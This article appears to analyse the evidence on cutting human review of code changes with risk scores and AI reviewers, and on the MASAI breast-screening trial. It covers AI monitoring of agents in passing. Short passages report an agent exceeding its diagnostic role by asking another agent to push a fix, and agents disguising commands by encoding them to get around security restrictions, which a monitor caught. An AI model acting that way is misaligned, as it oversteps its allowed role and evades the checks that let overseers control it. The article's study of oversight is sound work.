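At the strictest setting, the lift was about three times the 1.75 in CBP's 2012 figures for cargo, but the model would still have let through the changes that caused almost three-quarters of the incidents. To catch nearly nine in ten incidents, Meta would have had to hold back half of all changes. The model did almost as well on changes from another part of the company, which were not in its training data.

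Because the test used old records, "caught" means only that the model would have held back the harmful change. The developer might still have released it later without finding the fault.

Meta has good data for training such a score. Severe incidents are hard to overlook, so the company learns about the harmful changes that its score rated as safe and can train the next version on them. It can't do this with security holes that nobody has discovered.

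Meta's score has probably improved since 2024. Adams and colleagues describe a version that might catch 60 percent of the changes that cause incidents by flagging 10 percent of all changes. About 20 other tools at Meta now use it.

*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports even better results for a model at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service. Prime Video blocks every change during its freezes for live events, although only about 5 percent of changes have caused incidents. On records from 2024, the model flagged 78.8 percent of the harmful changes, and 92.6 percent of the changes it flagged were harmful.

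If 5 percent of the test changes were harmful, as in normal use, the model would flag only about 4,300 of every 100,000 changes and miss about 1,060 harmful ones. But if half of the test changes were harmful, only about 40 percent of the changes the model flagged in normal use would be harmful. Prime Video had not yet tried the model during a live event, and planned to run it in the background first, without letting it block anything.

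### Merging low-risk changes without a human reviewer

Meta now also uses the score to decide which changes need no human reviewer. Its system, RADAR, treats changes differently depending on who or what wrote them.

Many of Meta's AI-written changes come from runbooks, which are standing instructions for a routine job such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no incidents over the previous 60 days and people seldom rejected or reverted them. Each change must then have a risk score among the safest 50 percent for a runbook with a strong record, or the safest 20 percent for most other AI sources. For changes written by people, the usual limit is the safest 5 percent.

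Another AI model then reads the code and must find only safe kinds of change, such as added tests or tidier formatting, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. RADAR merges the AI-written change after a delay during which a person can object. It also limits how many changes each runbook can merge in a day, so that a faulty runbook can't flood the system.

By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

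Much of that difference must come from choosing safe changes. In the 2024 test, the safest half of changes caused 11.5 percent of incidents, so their incident rate was about an eighth of the rate for the riskier half. RADAR adds other conditions to the score. Its record is good evidence that Meta can identify a large group of changes that rarely cause trouble, but it doesn't show how many more problems people would have found by reading them.

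There is a little evidence on that second point. Experts reviewed the incidents afterward and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. A stronger test would send a random share of the qualifying changes to human reviewers anyway, but Adams and colleagues report no such test and no random audit of merged changes. They found no rise in incidents after Meta relaxed one threshold from the safest 25 percent to the safest 50 percent, though other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.

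The median review time was also 35 percent shorter with RADAR than for changes that people reviewed. The study reports that the total time to finish a change fell by "over 330%". Time can't fall by more than 100 percent, so this probably means that the work went several times faster.

Other companies have published accounts of similar systems. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) describe the one at Vercel, a website hosting company, in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes the one at Intercom, which makes customer-service software. Bates describes the one at Customer.io, a messaging company, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*. Clinton, deputy head of security at the AI company Anthropic, describes its rules in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*.

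| Company | What decides whether a person must review | Share that AI approves | Reported outcome | Do people sample the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | An AI label of high or low risk; people always review sensitive files and very large changes | 58 percent | No reverts among 671 changes | No random sample reported |
| Intercom | Several AI reviewers, which refuse large changes | Over 19 percent | No reverts in a pilot of just over 100 changes | No random sample reported |
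| Customer.io | Size and complexity, then the risk of the area, then evidence such as tests | Over 60 percent | No incidents in about 500 changes | No random sample reported |
| Anthropic | The risk level of that part of the code | Not published | Not published | Yes, with more from riskier code |

All four accounts come from the companies themselves, and three of the companies sell AI products. Even with no incidents in 500 changes, the true incident rate could be as high as 0.6 percent.

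Vercel's account is the most informative because it includes a comparison group. Its engineers could still request review of a low-risk change, and did so for 513 of them. They later reverted two of those, and none of the 671 that skipped review. If reviewed and unreviewed changes were equally likely to be reverted, both reverts would have fallen in the reviewed group about 19 percent of the time. The result is therefore no evidence that skipping review did harm, but engineers probably requested review for the harder changes, which would make the unreviewed group look safer.

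Vercel gave up little by making the change, since people had previously approved over half of all pull requests without comment. The AI model did mislabel some work, rating 8 percent of security changes as low risk. In the one rollback that followed an incident, however, the model had correctly labeled the pull request as high risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it anyway.

Reviewers may also have checked high-risk changes more carefully. After the average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2 percent of high-risk changes, up from 6.3 percent, and large high-risk changes got their first review in 9 hours instead of 24.7. This is a before-and-after comparison, and Vercel had also begun to tell reviewers which changes were risky, so the lighter load may not be the only cause. It is still some of the best evidence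 that people review important changes more carefully when they have fewer trivial ones to read.

Intercom's engineers reverted 0.53 percent of AI-written changes to its server code, compared with 5.39 percent of human-written ones. This comparison separates changes by who wrote them, so it cannot show whether human review was unnecessary. Agents drove over 93 percent of all pull requests, but AI approved only about 19 percent without a person, so people must still have approved most of the AI-written code. People may also have kept the hardest work for themselves, which could help explain their higher revert rate.

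### Senior approval and automated reviewers

Another way to limit human review is to require an experienced engineer's approval only when a change seems to need it. The best-known example is disputed. In March 2026, after a series of failures on Amazon's retail website, The Decoder, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that the company's junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change.

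Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement, that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that none involved AI-written code. Roytburg (2026) explains in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that in the one incident involving AI, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI agent took from an outdated internal page. But internal documents that Roytburg describes from CNBC's reporting promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

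Whatever Amazon decided, no public data show how many changes received extra approval or whether failures became less common. A rule based on AI use would also be a poor guide to risk once engineers use AI for nearly everything. Senior staff, who have the least time to spare, would then have to review almost every change by a junior engineer.

Automated reviewers can read every change. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system in which several AI agents look for bugs in a pull request, check each other's findings and rank them by severity. By March 2026, the company was running it on nearly every pull request. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent, and engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the findings as wrong. The second figure suggests that the system raises few false alarms, at least among the findings engineers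 judged, but neither figure measures how many bugs it misses.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, in a test on old changes, the company's review tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. All of those bugs had passed the checks in use at the time, so catching a third would be a real improvement, though about two-thirds would still have reached users.

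Thorough automated review is also fairly expensive, averaging $15 to $25 per pull request. At Vercel's rate of about 400 pull requests a week, that would be $6,000 to $10,000 a week, while Vercel pays about $51 a week for its risk labels. A company could save money by labeling every change and running the expensive review only on those with a high risk score, but it would then depend on the labels to find the changes worth reading.

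In March, people at Anthropic still gave final approval to each code change. According to Clinton's later account, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, can review and merge some code, but people must approve every change in certain codebases. By then, Claude was writing about 80 percent of the code the company merged.

The company logs every automated approval, and people read a sample weighted toward riskier changes. New AI reviewers start on trial, with a person approving their comments, and staff test them by trying to slip malicious changes past them. These are sensible ways to find out what an automated reviewer misses, but Clinton does not publish the sample size, what people found in it, or how many of the malicious test changes the reviewers caught.

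The final human check has caught at least one agent exceeding its role. After a model upgrade, an agent that was only supposed to diagnose incidents asked a code-writing agent to push a fix.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has gone further in letting automated reviewers act on what they find. Up to seven specialized AI reviewers check each code change for issues such as security and performance. The system approves clean code and blocks a change if it finds a serious problem.

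### Monitoring AI agents while they work

OpenAI has an automated monitor for its internal coding agents because reviewing finished code would not reveal everything an agent did while writing it. The monitor processes whole conversations, including the model's written reasoning and the commands it runs, and passes suspicious conversations to human reviewers. IT Brief UK reports that less than 0.1 percent of traffic falls outside the monitor's coverage, mostly in custom or local setups.

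People read very little of this material. According to LLMBase, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts that called for human review, many from staff testing the system. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as sustained scheming.

Some of the monitor's alerts were useful because they revealed agents trying to get around security restrictions, for example by encoding commands to disguise them. In one case, OpenAI found that the wording of its instructions had encouraged the behavior. Changing it made similar incidents less common but did not end them.

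The absence of alerts at the highest level is harder to interpret, because the monitor may have missed such behavior. Staff tests and reviews of a random sample of conversations without alerts could help show what it misses. But IT Brief UK reports that people see only the conversations that look problematic, a practice OpenAI defends partly on privacy grounds.

### One radiologist or two

The strongest evidence on varying the depth of human review comes from MASAI, a breast cancer screening trial in Sweden, because researchers assigned women at random and then followed them to see which cancers had been missed. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In one group of the trial, AI software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.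 *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the software also helped the radiologists interpret the images.

About 106,000 women took part. An early analysis of the first 80,033 was mainly a safety check. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, reports that 6.1 cancers were found per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the other group, a difference that could just barely be due to chance. The false alarm rate was 1.5 percent in both groups.

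Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026. The most important new measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. Radiologists missed some of these at screening, and others grew afterwards. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that radiologists found at screening.

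| | AI score decides | Always two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5 percent | 73.8 percent |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5 percent | 98.5 percent |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women, implied by the figures above | About 1.6 | About 1.8 |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent. If workload means the number of readings, only about 12 percent of examinations had a second reader. The trial is therefore strong evidence that Swedish hospitals could drop most second readings without missing more cancers.

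The trial is weaker evidence that radiologists using AI would miss fewer cancers. The AI group had 12 percent fewer interval cancers, which appear between screenings, but the difference was not statistically significant. Radiologists in that group found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have stayed hidden until a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The European position paper gives a more optimistic interpretation because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumors that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful.

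The trial introduced the scores and the help radiologists got in reading the images at the same time, so it cannot separate their effects. It also did not test leaving low-scoring images to the software alone. Norwegian data suggest that this would be risky. The software version used in the Swedish trial gave scores below 10 to about 13 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 55 percent of the interval cancers. With a newer version, the share fell to 6.5 percent for cancers found at screening but was almost unchanged for interval cancers.

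A hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software on 115,973 old mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the software cut reading time by 32 percent and raised the number of cancers found by 17.7 percent. But when the researchers ran it on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the new data differed so much from the old that they had to recalibrate the threshold.
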